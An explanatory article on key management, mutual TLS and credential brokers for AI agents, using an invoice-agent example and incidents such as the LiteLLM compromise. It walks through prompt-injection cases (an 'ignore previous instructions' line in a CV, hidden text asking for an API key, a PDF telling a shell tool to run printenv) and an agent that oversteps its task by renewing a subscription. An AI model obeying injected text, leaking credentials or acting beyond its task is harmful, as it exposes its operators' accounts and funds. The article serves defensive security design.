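# Key management and mutual TLS in AI agent systems

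## The parts of an agent system and the keys it uses

Key management is creating, storing, distributing, replacing and destroying cryptographic keys, the values that let their holder decrypt data or prove an identity. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web traffic. In mutual TLS (mTLS), both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. Key management and TLS are older than AI agents, but agents depend on them heavily. An agent logs in to services, communicates with software at other companies and runs on a model that may be worth stealing, all while acting on text that strangers may have written.

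An agent, here, is software that repeatedly consults a language model and acts on its output by calling tools, services or other agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes Internet standards. It treats an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program that needs its own identity. On that view, most of the standards an agent needs already exist.

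### An invoice agent and its parts

In this example, a company, the buyer, uses an agent to handle incoming invoices. The agent reads emails from suppliers and looks up purchase orders through the API (the interface for other programs) of an online accounting service. It then asks an agent at a second company, the payments company, to schedule a payment. The buyer trained its agent's model itself and treats the weights, the numbers that training produced, as a trade secret. It rents the GPUs, the processors that run the model, from a cloud provider.

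The model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a network connection or send an email. The ordinary program around it, the harness, does those things. One invoice goes through the following loop, which Kasselman and colleagues describe in much the same order:

1. The harness assembles the model context, which is all the text the model can read at that step: the buyer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the supplier's email and the results of earlier calls.
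2. The model returns text that names a tool, for instance "look up purchase order", and the values to pass to it.
3. The harness runs the tool, which may be a function on the same machine, a remote service or another agent.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and consults the model again, until the task is finished.

Some tools run code that the buyer does not fully trust, such as a program that opens PDF attachments. The harness can run these in a sandbox, an environment that limits files, processes and network access. A harness is easily mistaken for a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. A host is the machine that the software runs on. The example has two hosts, the buyer's own server for the harness and the rented GPU machine for the model.

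The most important boundary for keys is between the harness's memory and the model context. The harness can authenticate a request with a secret held in its memory without the model ever reading it. But the harness also copies tool output into the context, and that output can contain secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined add-on packages for agents and attributed 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found to debug logging, where a password that a programmer printed to check it ended up in the model context.

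### Keys, signatures, certificates and TLS

Shared-key encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast, so it suits very large files such as model weights. Its weakness is that someone has to get the key safely to everyone who needs the data.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone, since nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. The owner signs a message by computing *s* = Sign(private key, message). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, message, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message, so the check fails if an attacker changes one digit of a bank account number in the signed message.

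A valid signature shows that the signer holds a particular private key, but not whose key it is. A certificate contains a public key, the name of its subject, and a start and end date. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate to vouch that the key belongs to that subject. Each program that checks certificates keeps a list of CAs it trusts. The certificate is public, so only the matching private key needs protecting.

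When the harness connects to the accounting service over TLS, the two programs exchange temporary public values, from which each computes the same secret. The accounting server then sends its certificate and a signature over the messages exchanged so far. The harness checks that a CA on its list vouches for the certificate, that the name in the certificate matches the service it is connecting to, and that the signature is valid. After that, both sides encrypt their traffic with keys derived from the shared secret.

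*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) requires the channel that TLS sets up to keep data confidential and expose any tampering, even if an attacker has complete control of the network. It is the current specification, announced in July 2026 as the replacement for RFC 8446 (RFC Editor, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). The server always authenticates itself. Client authentication is optional, and ordinary TLS skips it, so the accounting service cannot tell from the handshake who is calling. The harness has to identify itself afterwards by sending a credential, usually an API key, through the encrypted channel.

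With these terms in place, the keys of the invoice system look like this:

| Key or credential | Purpose | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Reading supplier emails | Harness |
| Accounting API key | Calling the accounting service | Harness, or a broker that makes the call for it |
| Model-server credential | Letting the harness, and nobody else, query the model | Harness |
| Invoice agent's private key and certificate | Proving its identity to the payments agent | Buyer's agent software, outside the model |
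| Payments agent's private key and certificate | Proving its identity to the invoice agent | Payments company |
| Private keys of the mail, accounting and model servers | Proving the server's identity in TLS | Operator of each server |
| CA signing keys | Issuing certificates to agents and servers | Each CA |
| TLS session keys | Encrypting one connection | Both endpoints, in memory |
| Data key | Encrypting the model weights | GPU host, in memory, while it decrypts them |
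| Key-encryption key | Encrypting the data key | Buyer's key-management service |
| Attestation key | Signing evidence of what the GPU host runs | The host's hardware |

The model holds none of these keys. Kasselman and colleagues write that the model MUST NOT have access to the agent's credentials or to those that its tools and services need. The capitalized "MUST NOT" is the IETF's notation for a strict requirement.

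### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The accounting API key is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it without showing that they also hold a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*).

According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000. The provider could not tell the attacker's requests from METR's by the key alone.

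With proof of possession, a client authenticates by signing with a private key that it never sends. If the provider had required this, the agent's software would have signed data specific to each connection or request, and the provider would have checked the signature against the agent's public key. An attacker who got the model to print its entire context would have found no private key there. A signature captured in transit would have been of little use, because it would have been valid only for that connection or request. The attacker could still have run up charges through the dashboard for as long as it stayed open, since the agent's software would have kept signing. Proof of possession also doesn't help once someone copies the private key from a readable file. Kasselman and colleagues suggest, but do not require, hardware-backed or isolated storage to protect against such copying.

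They also call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, because these keys are bearer credentials that usually last a long time, are awkward to replace and don't identify who is using them. But many services, including the accounting service in the example, accept nothing else.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, text in material the agent reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it.

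David C's title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filters can lower the odds of a successful injection, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever rule it out. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

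Suppose the buyer has put the accounting API key in the agent's instructions so that the model can include it in requests. A supplier's email then arrives with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to quote the accounting key in the reply to confirm the new bank details. The model can now write a reply containing the key, and the harness sends it. This leak happens without anyone guessing a password or logging in to the server, while every program works as its developers intended. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) identifies this mixing of secrets and untrusted text in one context as the core risk of prompt injection through documents. According to the paper, scanning the output for strings that look like keys is a weak remedy because the model can encode the key or reveal it piece by piece over several turns.

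A secret in the context also gets copied elsewhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists copies in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a product to prevent this, but the list follows from how a harness operates.

Ordinary deception, without any hidden command, can be enough to make an agent leak account information. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models synthetic account details and sent the models to fictional websites, some legitimate and some phishing. It counted a leak only when a model submitted information from the accounts. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, the models leaked in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing runs. When the user asked the agent only to sort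 the inbox, every model leaked less, but the models also left many legitimate tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of those runs and failed to complete 88.3% of the legitimate tasks.

One of the errors concerns TLS directly. The models often checked the site's name but overlooked that the connection was unencrypted. Opus 4.8 leaked on average in 51.6% of such cases, compared with 4.7% when the page showed a certificate warning. The pages were simulated, so the percentages will not carry over to deployed agents. A harness can refuse unencrypted connections every time, so there is little reason to leave that check to a model.

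Taking the key out of the context protects the key but leaves the agent's authority unchanged. As Kenney and colleagues point out, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation, so the white text could instead contain an instruction to pay a new account. An agent can also misuse its authority without an attacker. In an OpenAI example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but signing a contract was never part of the agent's task.

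David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing information from a party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from doing its job, because it could not request any payment after reading a supplier's email. The buyer therefore needs a check on payments that does not depend on the model.

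### Four adversaries

An attacker needs only the address of the invoice mailbox to control what the agent reads. The defense for credentials is to keep them where the model cannot read them, for instance with a credential broker, a trusted component that makes authenticated calls on the agent's behalf.

A thief who copies an agent's credential can use it without the agent. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), Microsoft has seen attackers use ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents plan and carry out intrusions. The attackers used it to search the code-hosting site GitHub for leaked secrets and break into cloud accounts with those that still worked. In one case an ARTEX agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes, so even a one-hour credential could have lasted long enough.

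Services that store many customers' keys are targets too. *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (Global Security Mag, 2026) reports that an attack on OpenCode Console, which manages users' credentials for AI providers, left some users with unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. *The modern attack chain* (Help Net Security, 2026), an opinion piece on the breaches at Vercel and Composio, stresses that stolen OAuth tokens, which give an application access to an account without its password, still work after a password reset. The buyer's mailbox token could well be an OAuth token. Short lifetimes and prompt revocation (cancelling a credential before it expires) limit what a thief can do, and proof of possession leaves fewer usable credentials to copy.

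An impostor on the network may pose as either company. With ordinary TLS, the invoice agent can detect a false payments agent, because the impostor cannot sign with the real agent's private key. The payments agent cannot detect a false invoice agent in the same way, because ordinary TLS does not require the client to prove its identity. Mutual TLS requires the client to sign with its own private key too.

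The last adversary is someone with access to the hardware, such as an administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the GPU host. Encryption protects the weights on disk, but the machine must decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read its memory. A trusted execution environment shields a program's memory from the machine's owner. The buyer can withhold the key until the environment's attestation, which is evidence of the machine's hardware and software, has been checked.

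| Adversary | Aim in the example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Controls what the agent reads | Make the model disclose the accounting key | Credentials outside the model context |
| Holds a copied credential | Use the accounting service as the buyer | Short lifetimes, revocation, proof of possession |
| Impostor on the network | Request a payment as the invoice agent | Mutual TLS |
| Has access to the hardware | Copy the model weights | Encrypted weights, with key release after attestation |

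A single attacker can fit more than one row. The one who stole from METR began by typing messages to an agent and ended up with a copy of a key. After that, only the provider could have stopped the spending, by rejecting the key, and no change to the agent's instructions would have helped.

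## How credentials reach a model and leak from it

Credential isolation means keeping a secret where a particular component or attacker cannot read it, whatever they do. This may be the model, a program that the agent runs, or an intruder who controls the whole machine. A key can be isolated from one of these and exposed to another, so calling a key "isolated" means little without specifying what it is isolated from.

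### Four boundaries

The four relevant boundaries in the invoice system are the model context, the agent's process (the running harness), the sandbox for untrusted tools, and the host.

| The accounting key stays outside | Who can still read it | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The model context | The harness and the programs it starts | A tool prints the key and the harness copies the output into the context |
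| The agent's process | Other programs on the host that can open the file where the key is stored | A malicious package reads the file |
| The sandbox | The harness and the rest of the host | A bug in the harness writes the key to a log |
| The host | The separate machine that holds the key | An intruder takes over that machine |

A key in the harness's memory is outside the sandbox that opens PDF attachments, but inside the agent's process. Moving the key to another machine protects it best against copying, but an intruder on the agent's host can still misuse it by asking that machine to make calls.

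Many developers put keys in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. By default, the program passes a copy to any other program it starts. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post by the login-service vendor Auth0, uses this approach. In its example, the model chooses a device and a message, and an ordinary function reads the key from the environment, calls the notification service and returns the result. The model never receives the key, although the key is in the agent's process.

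This works as long as the model can only call functions of that kind. Suppose the invoice agent also has a shell tool for repairing damaged attachments, and the tool runs any command the model writes. A supplier's PDF contains an instruction to run `printenv` if the file does not open properly. If the model runs the command, it prints every environment variable, including the accounting key that the shell inherited from the harness, and the harness adds the output to the context. It is therefore better to check whether any action the model can request would bring the secret into the context, not just whether the secret is there at the start.

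Starting the shell with an empty environment defeats this particular command. On Linux, though, a program can often read the starting environment of another program running under the same user account, so the shell also needs its own account or a sandbox. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a real incident of this type, in which a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents and made them leak secrets from their environment through the code-hosting site.

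### The five stages of a leak

Kenney and colleagues divide a credential leak into five stages. In the invoice system they could look like this:

1. Introduction. A developer gives the "look up purchase order" tool a required field for the API key, then adds the accounting key to the agent's instructions so that the model can fill in the field. Auth0's post describes the same mistake in a tool for push notifications.
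2. Propagation. The harness sends the instructions to the model server at every step and saves the conversation for later review. When a lookup fails, the error message repeats the whole request, including the key. Anyone at the buyer who can read the error log now has access to the accounting service.
3. Trigger. A supplier's email contains hidden text asking for the key. No attacker is strictly necessary, since a supplier might ask why an invoice is late and the model might paste the failed request into its answer.
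4. Execution. The buyer created the key with full permissions because that was the default. Whoever holds it can change a supplier's bank details as well as look up purchase orders.
5. Persistence. The key has no end date. The thief uses it from another computer months later, after the buyer has corrected the agent's instructions and deleted the email.

According to Kenney and colleagues, isolation can eliminate introduction and propagation, provided that no reusable credential enters the model's context or any running state that the agent's code can see. The accounting key does not meet the second requirement, because the agent's code can see it in the shell's environment.

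Isolation keeps the key out of the model's reply because the model never receives it, but the trigger remains. The hidden text still reaches the model, which may follow it. Isolation also doesn't limit execution, because the agent keeps its authority. Limiting that authority requires a key with fewer permissions and a check outside the model. Persistence remains a problem for any copy of the key that leaks another way, such as from a server backup.

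Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats, on a scale up to 25, before and after moving keys into their company's product. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments by people whose company sells the product, not measurements, but the pattern is consistent with the stages above.

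### How often credentials leak

The most widely cited counts come from GitGuardian, a vendor that scans public code for secrets. Kenney and colleagues cite its 2024 count of 23.8 million secrets in public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey, apparently GitGuardian's next edition, that found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 and an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and 2,117 of them (about 9%) were valid.

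As Kenney and colleagues point out about the earlier edition, such totals depend on what the vendor's detectors recognise and how the vendor removes duplicates, and a detected string may not be a working key. The totals also count secrets that people published in code, whether or not a model ever read them. They still show that anyone who searches can find a large supply of keys.

Tool servers add to that supply because most need a credential to work. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. Static API keys or personal access tokens were the method for 53%, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue tokens with an expiry date and limited permissions.

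Chen and colleagues measured leaks from agent software by testing skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They randomly sampled a tenth of a skill marketplace, or 17,022 skills, and used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow these to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with a coding agent and fake credentials. Each credential carried a unique marker so they could trace a leak to its skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction in the material it read.

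Three reviewers then compared what the flagged skills had done with what their documentation described. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and judged that 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 through malice. In 394 skills the credential appeared in printed output, the same route as in the `printenv` example. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the longer-lasting token used to get new ones, so a user could ask the agent to show them.

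The 3.1% is a share of published skills, not of skills in use, because the study did not weight them by installations. It may also be too low, because nearly half of the sample contained none of the researchers' keywords and was never run in the container, and each test stopped after two minutes. The study would have missed a skill that leaks an unusual kind of credential or leaks one late in a long task.

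### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards application requests to many model providers, so the machines running it often hold many API keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how they think the attack happened. LiteLLM's automated release system ran the latest version of a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. All steps of the release system shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables. The scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

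According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code appears to have searched for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. One of the two versions, 1.82.8, also included a Python startup file. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) explains that such a file runs whenever Python starts, even in a program that never uses LiteLLM.

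The theft required neither prompt injection nor a model. If the buyer's harness had installed one of these versions, the malicious code would have taken the accounting key from the environment without touching the model's context. Keeping the key on a different machine would have protected it from that code.

Sources disagree widely about the scale of the LiteLLM attack. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft proposal for keeping long-lived keys away from agents, Hartman (2026) estimates more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 affected "corporate identities". LiteLLM's incident report, which Hartman cites for the attack, gives neither a data volume nor a victim count.

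The 500,000 figure probably comes from the news site BleepingComputer. In its report, which Fixed Intel reposted, unnamed sources put the number of "data exfils" at about 500,000, many of them duplicates. BleepingComputer could not confirm this independently. An exfil is presumably one upload of stolen data, and a single build server can produce many, so 500,000 exfils are not evidence of 500,000 identities.

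Hudson Rock, a threat-intelligence vendor, later obtained an archive of the stolen data and published its analysis on InfoStealers. The archive was 153 GB, about half of Hartman's volume, and contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. The true number of organisations could be higher, because many files contained working secrets but nothing to identify their owner. *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), by the security vendor CloudSEK, gives similar figures of more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines (automated build and release jobs). CloudSEK warns that these figures are reconstructed exposure, not confirmed compromise. Its pipeline count nearly matches the number of files in the archive, so both firms were probably counting the same data, which would make the second figure weak confirmation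 of the first.

Sources disagree on how long the attack lasted and how many downloads occurred. LiteLLM puts its length at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, from the company that reported the malware, counts 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine, so its figures deserve the most weight. Download counts can still overstate the number of victims, because one company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

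PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, was unaffected because its developers had specified an exact version of every component. PyPI recommends doing the same, and also suggests refusing packages less than, say, three days old. A three-day wait would have kept both malicious versions off the buyer's server.

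The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes a wider campaign in which the group behind the attack compromised several widely used developer and security tools. HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools* advises victims to treat the stolen credentials as a lasting risk, because associated criminals are likely to use them long after the original theft. A victim who removes the malicious package but keeps the same keys is still exposed.

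### Instructions, ignore files and output filters

Developers often leave a key where the model can read it and add a safeguard. The simplest safeguard is an instruction never to reveal the key. Auth0 objects that a model follows instructions only with some probability, and that a well-written injection can get around them. The instruction may still make the model less likely to reveal the key unprompted in an ordinary conversation, but the buyer has no way to know how much it helps or which attacks it helps against.

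An ignore file lists files that a coding agent should not open, and developers commonly include their password files. Auth0 recommends keeping ignore files because they stop the agent from reading the listed files while it explores a project. They do not protect a key that the developer's code has already placed in the instructions or a tool description. If the agent applies the list only to its own file reader, a shell command may still print a listed file.

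An output filter scans text for anything that looks like a key and removes it. The encoding tricks described earlier can defeat it, and Kenney and colleagues note that pattern matching can also miss credential formats its patterns don't cover. Filters are more useful against accidental leaks. Most of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found involved printed output, and a filter between the tools and the model context could catch many of these before they reach the model. The buyer can also improve on general patterns by having the filter search for the exact accounting key, which finds every unaltered copy. An alert from the filter then means the buyer needs to replace the key.

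Running the filter in a separate process, with settings that the agent cannot change, also prevents a compromised agent from switching it off. Ganesan lists safeguards inside the agent as a recurring cause of failure, because content that takes over the agent can disable them too. In one group of attacks, settings files in a code repository bypassed the prompts that ask users whether to trust the repository.

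### The IETF draft's rule

Kasselman and colleagues state that the model MUST NOT have access to credentials, a rule that does not allow for these substitutes. They want to keep the model from using credentials, exposing them, or disclosing them under prompt injection.

The word "access" makes the rule stricter than a ban on keys in prompts. An agent with a shell that can print the accounting key breaks the rule on any natural reading, even if nobody runs the command. But the rule covers only the model's access, so a harness complies if it keeps the key in its own process and never shows it to the model. The malicious LiteLLM code could still have stolen that key. The draft also recommends short lifetimes for credentials.

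The rule does not yet bind anyone. It comes from an individual draft, which its authors submitted themselves and no IETF working group has adopted. The authors, who work for companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, intend it as an informational document, not a standard. Revision 03, from July 2026, expires on 7 January 2027. Authors can change or replace such drafts at any time, and the IETF asks readers to cite them only as "work in progress".

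## Brokers that authenticate for the agent

A company can protect keys from malicious packages as well as from the model by moving them out of the harness and into a credential broker. Most brokers are proxies, programs that receive a request and pass it on. The agent sends the request without a key, and the broker adds the key before forwarding it.

### One call through a proxying broker

Suppose the invoice agent needs to look up a purchase order, and the buyer keeps the accounting key in a broker on a separate machine. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* traces a request through Agent Vault, an open-source broker that Infisical makes. In the invoice system, with a policy check of the kind Hartman proposes, the path would be:

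1. The harness builds a request to the accounting service. Where the key belongs, it puts a placeholder such as `__accounting_key__`, which is useless to a thief.
2. The network settings send the request to the broker instead of the accounting service.
3. The broker checks which agent is calling, for example by a token that works only at the broker.
4. The broker finds the rule for the accounting service's address and checks that this agent may make this kind of request there.
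5. The broker decrypts the accounting key into its own memory and puts it where the placeholder was.
6. The broker sends the completed request to the accounting service, which sees an ordinary authenticated call.
7. The broker passes the response back to the harness, ideally after removing any copy of the key.

Agent Vault redirects the traffic with `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable that many web clients read to find a proxy. A program can ignore this variable, so Hartman wants the network to force traffic through the broker. Firewall rules can block direct connections from the agent to the service. Alternatively, the agent's DNS, which turns names into network addresses, can return the broker's address for the service's name.

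A request that bypasses the broker carries no accounting key, so the accounting service will reject it. Bypassing the broker is still a risk because the agent may have found a different key on the same machine or may be sending the buyer's invoices to a stranger.

Infisical recommends running the broker on its own host. Two containers on one host share the operating system's kernel, so an intruder who can exploit the kernel can get from the agent to the keys. Infisical also recommends keeping the broker close to the agent, since an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row and each one goes through the broker. Only the agent's private network should be able to reach the broker, because a broker with a public address could make authenticated calls for anyone on the Internet.

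### How a broker changes an encrypted request

To insert a key into a request that TLS protects, the broker splits the connection in two. It creates a certificate in the accounting service's name and signs it with its own CA. The harness accepts the certificate because the buyer has added the broker's CA to its trusted list. The harness then encrypts the request for the broker, which decrypts it, inserts the key and sends it to the real service over a second TLS connection. This is TLS interception, which many companies already use to inspect employees' web traffic.

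Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced traffic interception for the company's sandboxes in April. When a sandbox starts, Cloudflare creates a temporary CA and configures common software, such as Python's web library and Git, to trust it. Only traffic on ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, passes through the code that adds credentials.

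Trusting the broker's CA creates several risks. A CA can sign a certificate for any name, so a thief who gets its private key can impersonate any website to the programs in the sandbox. A temporary CA for one sandbox limits the damage, while a permanent one shared across the company would expose every agent that trusts it. The broker can also read everything it intercepts, including supplier emails and bank details in calls that need no key. The harness no longer receives the accounting service's real certificate, so if the broker doesn't check that certificate properly, it may send the real key to an impostor.

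Interception also breaks some connections. Some programs accept only a particular certificate or public key for a service (pinning) and reject the broker's substitute. The buyer has to exempt their connections, and the broker then cannot add a key or inspect the request. Mutual TLS also fails, because the agent's signature covers a handshake that now ends at the broker. The invoice agent's connection to the payments agent therefore has to bypass interception, unless the broker holds the agent's private key and makes the connection itself.

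A proxy that leaves TLS intact avoids these problems but cannot insert a key. It also has limited information about the destination. Anthropic warns that the default proxy for its coding agent's sandbox relies on the hostname the client supplies. Code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved hostname when it opens the connection, then request a different site inside the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting.

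Interception is also unnecessary if the agent addresses the broker by the broker's own name. The broker then doesn't need to impersonate another server, but the buyer has to configure every tool to use the new address. Infisical prefers interception because existing command-line programs and libraries keep working unchanged.

### Three ways to broker a credential

Proxying is one of three models in Hartman's CB4A draft. The others give the agent a credential that it can use directly.

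| Model | What the agent receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxying | No credential for the service | Works with services that accept only static keys | Every call takes an extra hop and depends on the broker |
| B: minting | A token that lasts seconds to minutes | The agent calls the service directly | The agent holds a working credential, and the service must be able to issue one |
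| C: handing over | The long-lived key, which the broker revokes after the task | Simple to build | The key stays valid if revocation fails |

In minting, the broker uses the long-lived credential to ask the service for a short-lived token with fewer permissions. The large cloud platforms and GitHub can all issue such tokens. The agent cannot renew its token, so it has to ask the broker for a new one. Hartman recommends minting wherever a service supports it, with proxying as the fallback. He advises against handing keys to the agent except for old services that leave no alternative.

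Hartman's comparison slightly overstates the strengths of two models. Hartman lists minting as having no single point of failure, but no agent can get a new token while the broker is down, and a token may last only a minute. Hartman also says that handing over works with any API, but the service must let the broker revoke keys automatically. Revocation destroys the key, so the broker needs a new one for each task. This model is impractical if an administrator has to create accounting keys by hand on a web page.

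The draft has no formal standing. Hartman submitted it as an individual in March 2026, and that first version was due to expire on 30 September.

### Separating the decision from the keys

A broker has to judge requests and hold keys, and Hartman gives these jobs to separate components. The policy decision point (PDP) decides whether to grant a request, and the credential delivery point (CDP), which makes no decisions, is the only one of the two with access to credentials.

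The agent sends the PDP a signed form that names the service, the action and how long it needs access. In Hartman's example, an agent asks for 60 seconds of permission to post a message in a team's chat channel. The PDP compares the form with its rules and the agent's usual behaviour, and may grant less than the agent asked for. If it approves, it signs the decision and sends it to the CDP. The CDP fetches the long-lived credential, creates the token and immediately wipes the credential from its memory. A log that neither component can edit records each step, and the CDP issues no tokens if the log stops working.

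The split helps because the PDP processes text supplied by agents, so it is more likely than the CDP to contain an exploitable bug. An intruder who takes over the PDP cannot read any keys. They can approve any request, though, so if they also control an agent, the CDP will give that agent tokens. An intruder who takes over the CDP doesn't need approvals, because credentials pass through its memory. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that minting cannot remove it entirely.

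He also claims that the design has the same security properties on a single laptop as in a large company. This is hard to reconcile with Infisical's advice about separate hosts. On one laptop, an intruder who gains full control of the operating system gets the PDP, the CDP and the keys.

### Whether an agent may hold a short-lived token

Posta argues in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that Hartman's order of preference is backward for most companies today. He would make proxying the main method so that the agent never receives a reusable credential.

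Hartman argues for minting mainly on grounds of speed and scale. A proxy handles every call and can become a bottleneck, while a minting broker handles only requests for tokens. A proxy must also understand the request format of each service it calls. Because someone could copy a minted token from the agent's memory, Hartman uses DPoP, a proof-of-possession standard, to bind the token to a private key that the agent holds.

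Posta agrees that this would work if every service checked the proof. But services accept API keys, GitHub's personal access tokens and most OAuth tokens for business software without such a check. Without it, a minted token is a bearer token in the memory of a program that an attacker's text can steer. A shorter lifetime leaves less time for misuse, but a prepared attacker needs little. Posta writes for agentgateway, a product that works by proxying, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check which services verify DPoP.

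Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* raises a different concern, which is that giving an agent a narrowly limited token assumes something about what the model cannot do with it, and models keep getting more capable. Anthropic's engineers chose to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox where the model's code runs.

An agent behind a proxy still has to identify itself to the broker, so "holding nothing" is a slight exaggeration. In Infisical's product, for instance, each request carries the agent's own Infisical token. Someone who steals that token and can reach the broker can use any key the broker would use for the agent. But the stolen token works only at the broker, where the buyer can block it immediately, while a minted token may work from anywhere until it expires.

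Another advantage of proxying, for an agent that handles money, is that the proxy receives every request and can check the amount and recipient. A minting broker receives only the request for a token, so it can limit later calls only through the permissions the service supports. The accounting service accepts only a static key, so the broker has to proxy those requests. Minting is reasonable for the mailbox, because the provider can issue short-lived tokens and a search may take many calls.

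Some proposals combine the two. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another draft, keeps OAuth tokens away from agents but gives each agent a delegation token for specific operations.

### Tests of a commercial broker

Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could obtain the keys in their company's product, Corvic Security Vault. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. In each, they gave a sandbox access to one external service through a connector, a stored record that pairs a credential with the address where the broker may use it. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, a source of economic data.

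They ran 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each in advance. Five probes tested whether the credential went only to its own service. Ten more covered the process's environment, files on disk, unrelated websites, the program's own view of its requests, and the internal address where cloud machines can fetch credentials, with two probes for each. The last probe tested whether an authenticated call worked at all.

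That call was the positive control. A program without a credential requested the logged-in user's account from GitHub, and GitHub returned it, so the broker must have added the key. This control was needed because a sandbox with no network connection would also have passed the other tests. As negative controls, the researchers sent requests to OpenAI's API and to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive. No echo service returned a credential, and OpenAI's API rejected the calls as unauthenticated.

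All 16 probes gave the expected security result. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, none of which looked like a secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. The two cloud credential addresses did not respond within six seconds.

The FRED connector, however, failed. The broker was set to put the key in a header, one of the labelled fields at the start of a web request, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the security probes because nothing leaked. They conclude that storing a key in one place doesn't guarantee that it is configured correctly.

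The failure also weakens the evidence a little. The study searched for credential files only with the FRED connector attached, and never showed that this connector could deliver a working key. The GitHub connector did deliver one, but the researchers searched the environment and request headers when testing it, not the disk. Their scans also relied on familiar key formats and variable names, and could have missed an unusual key.

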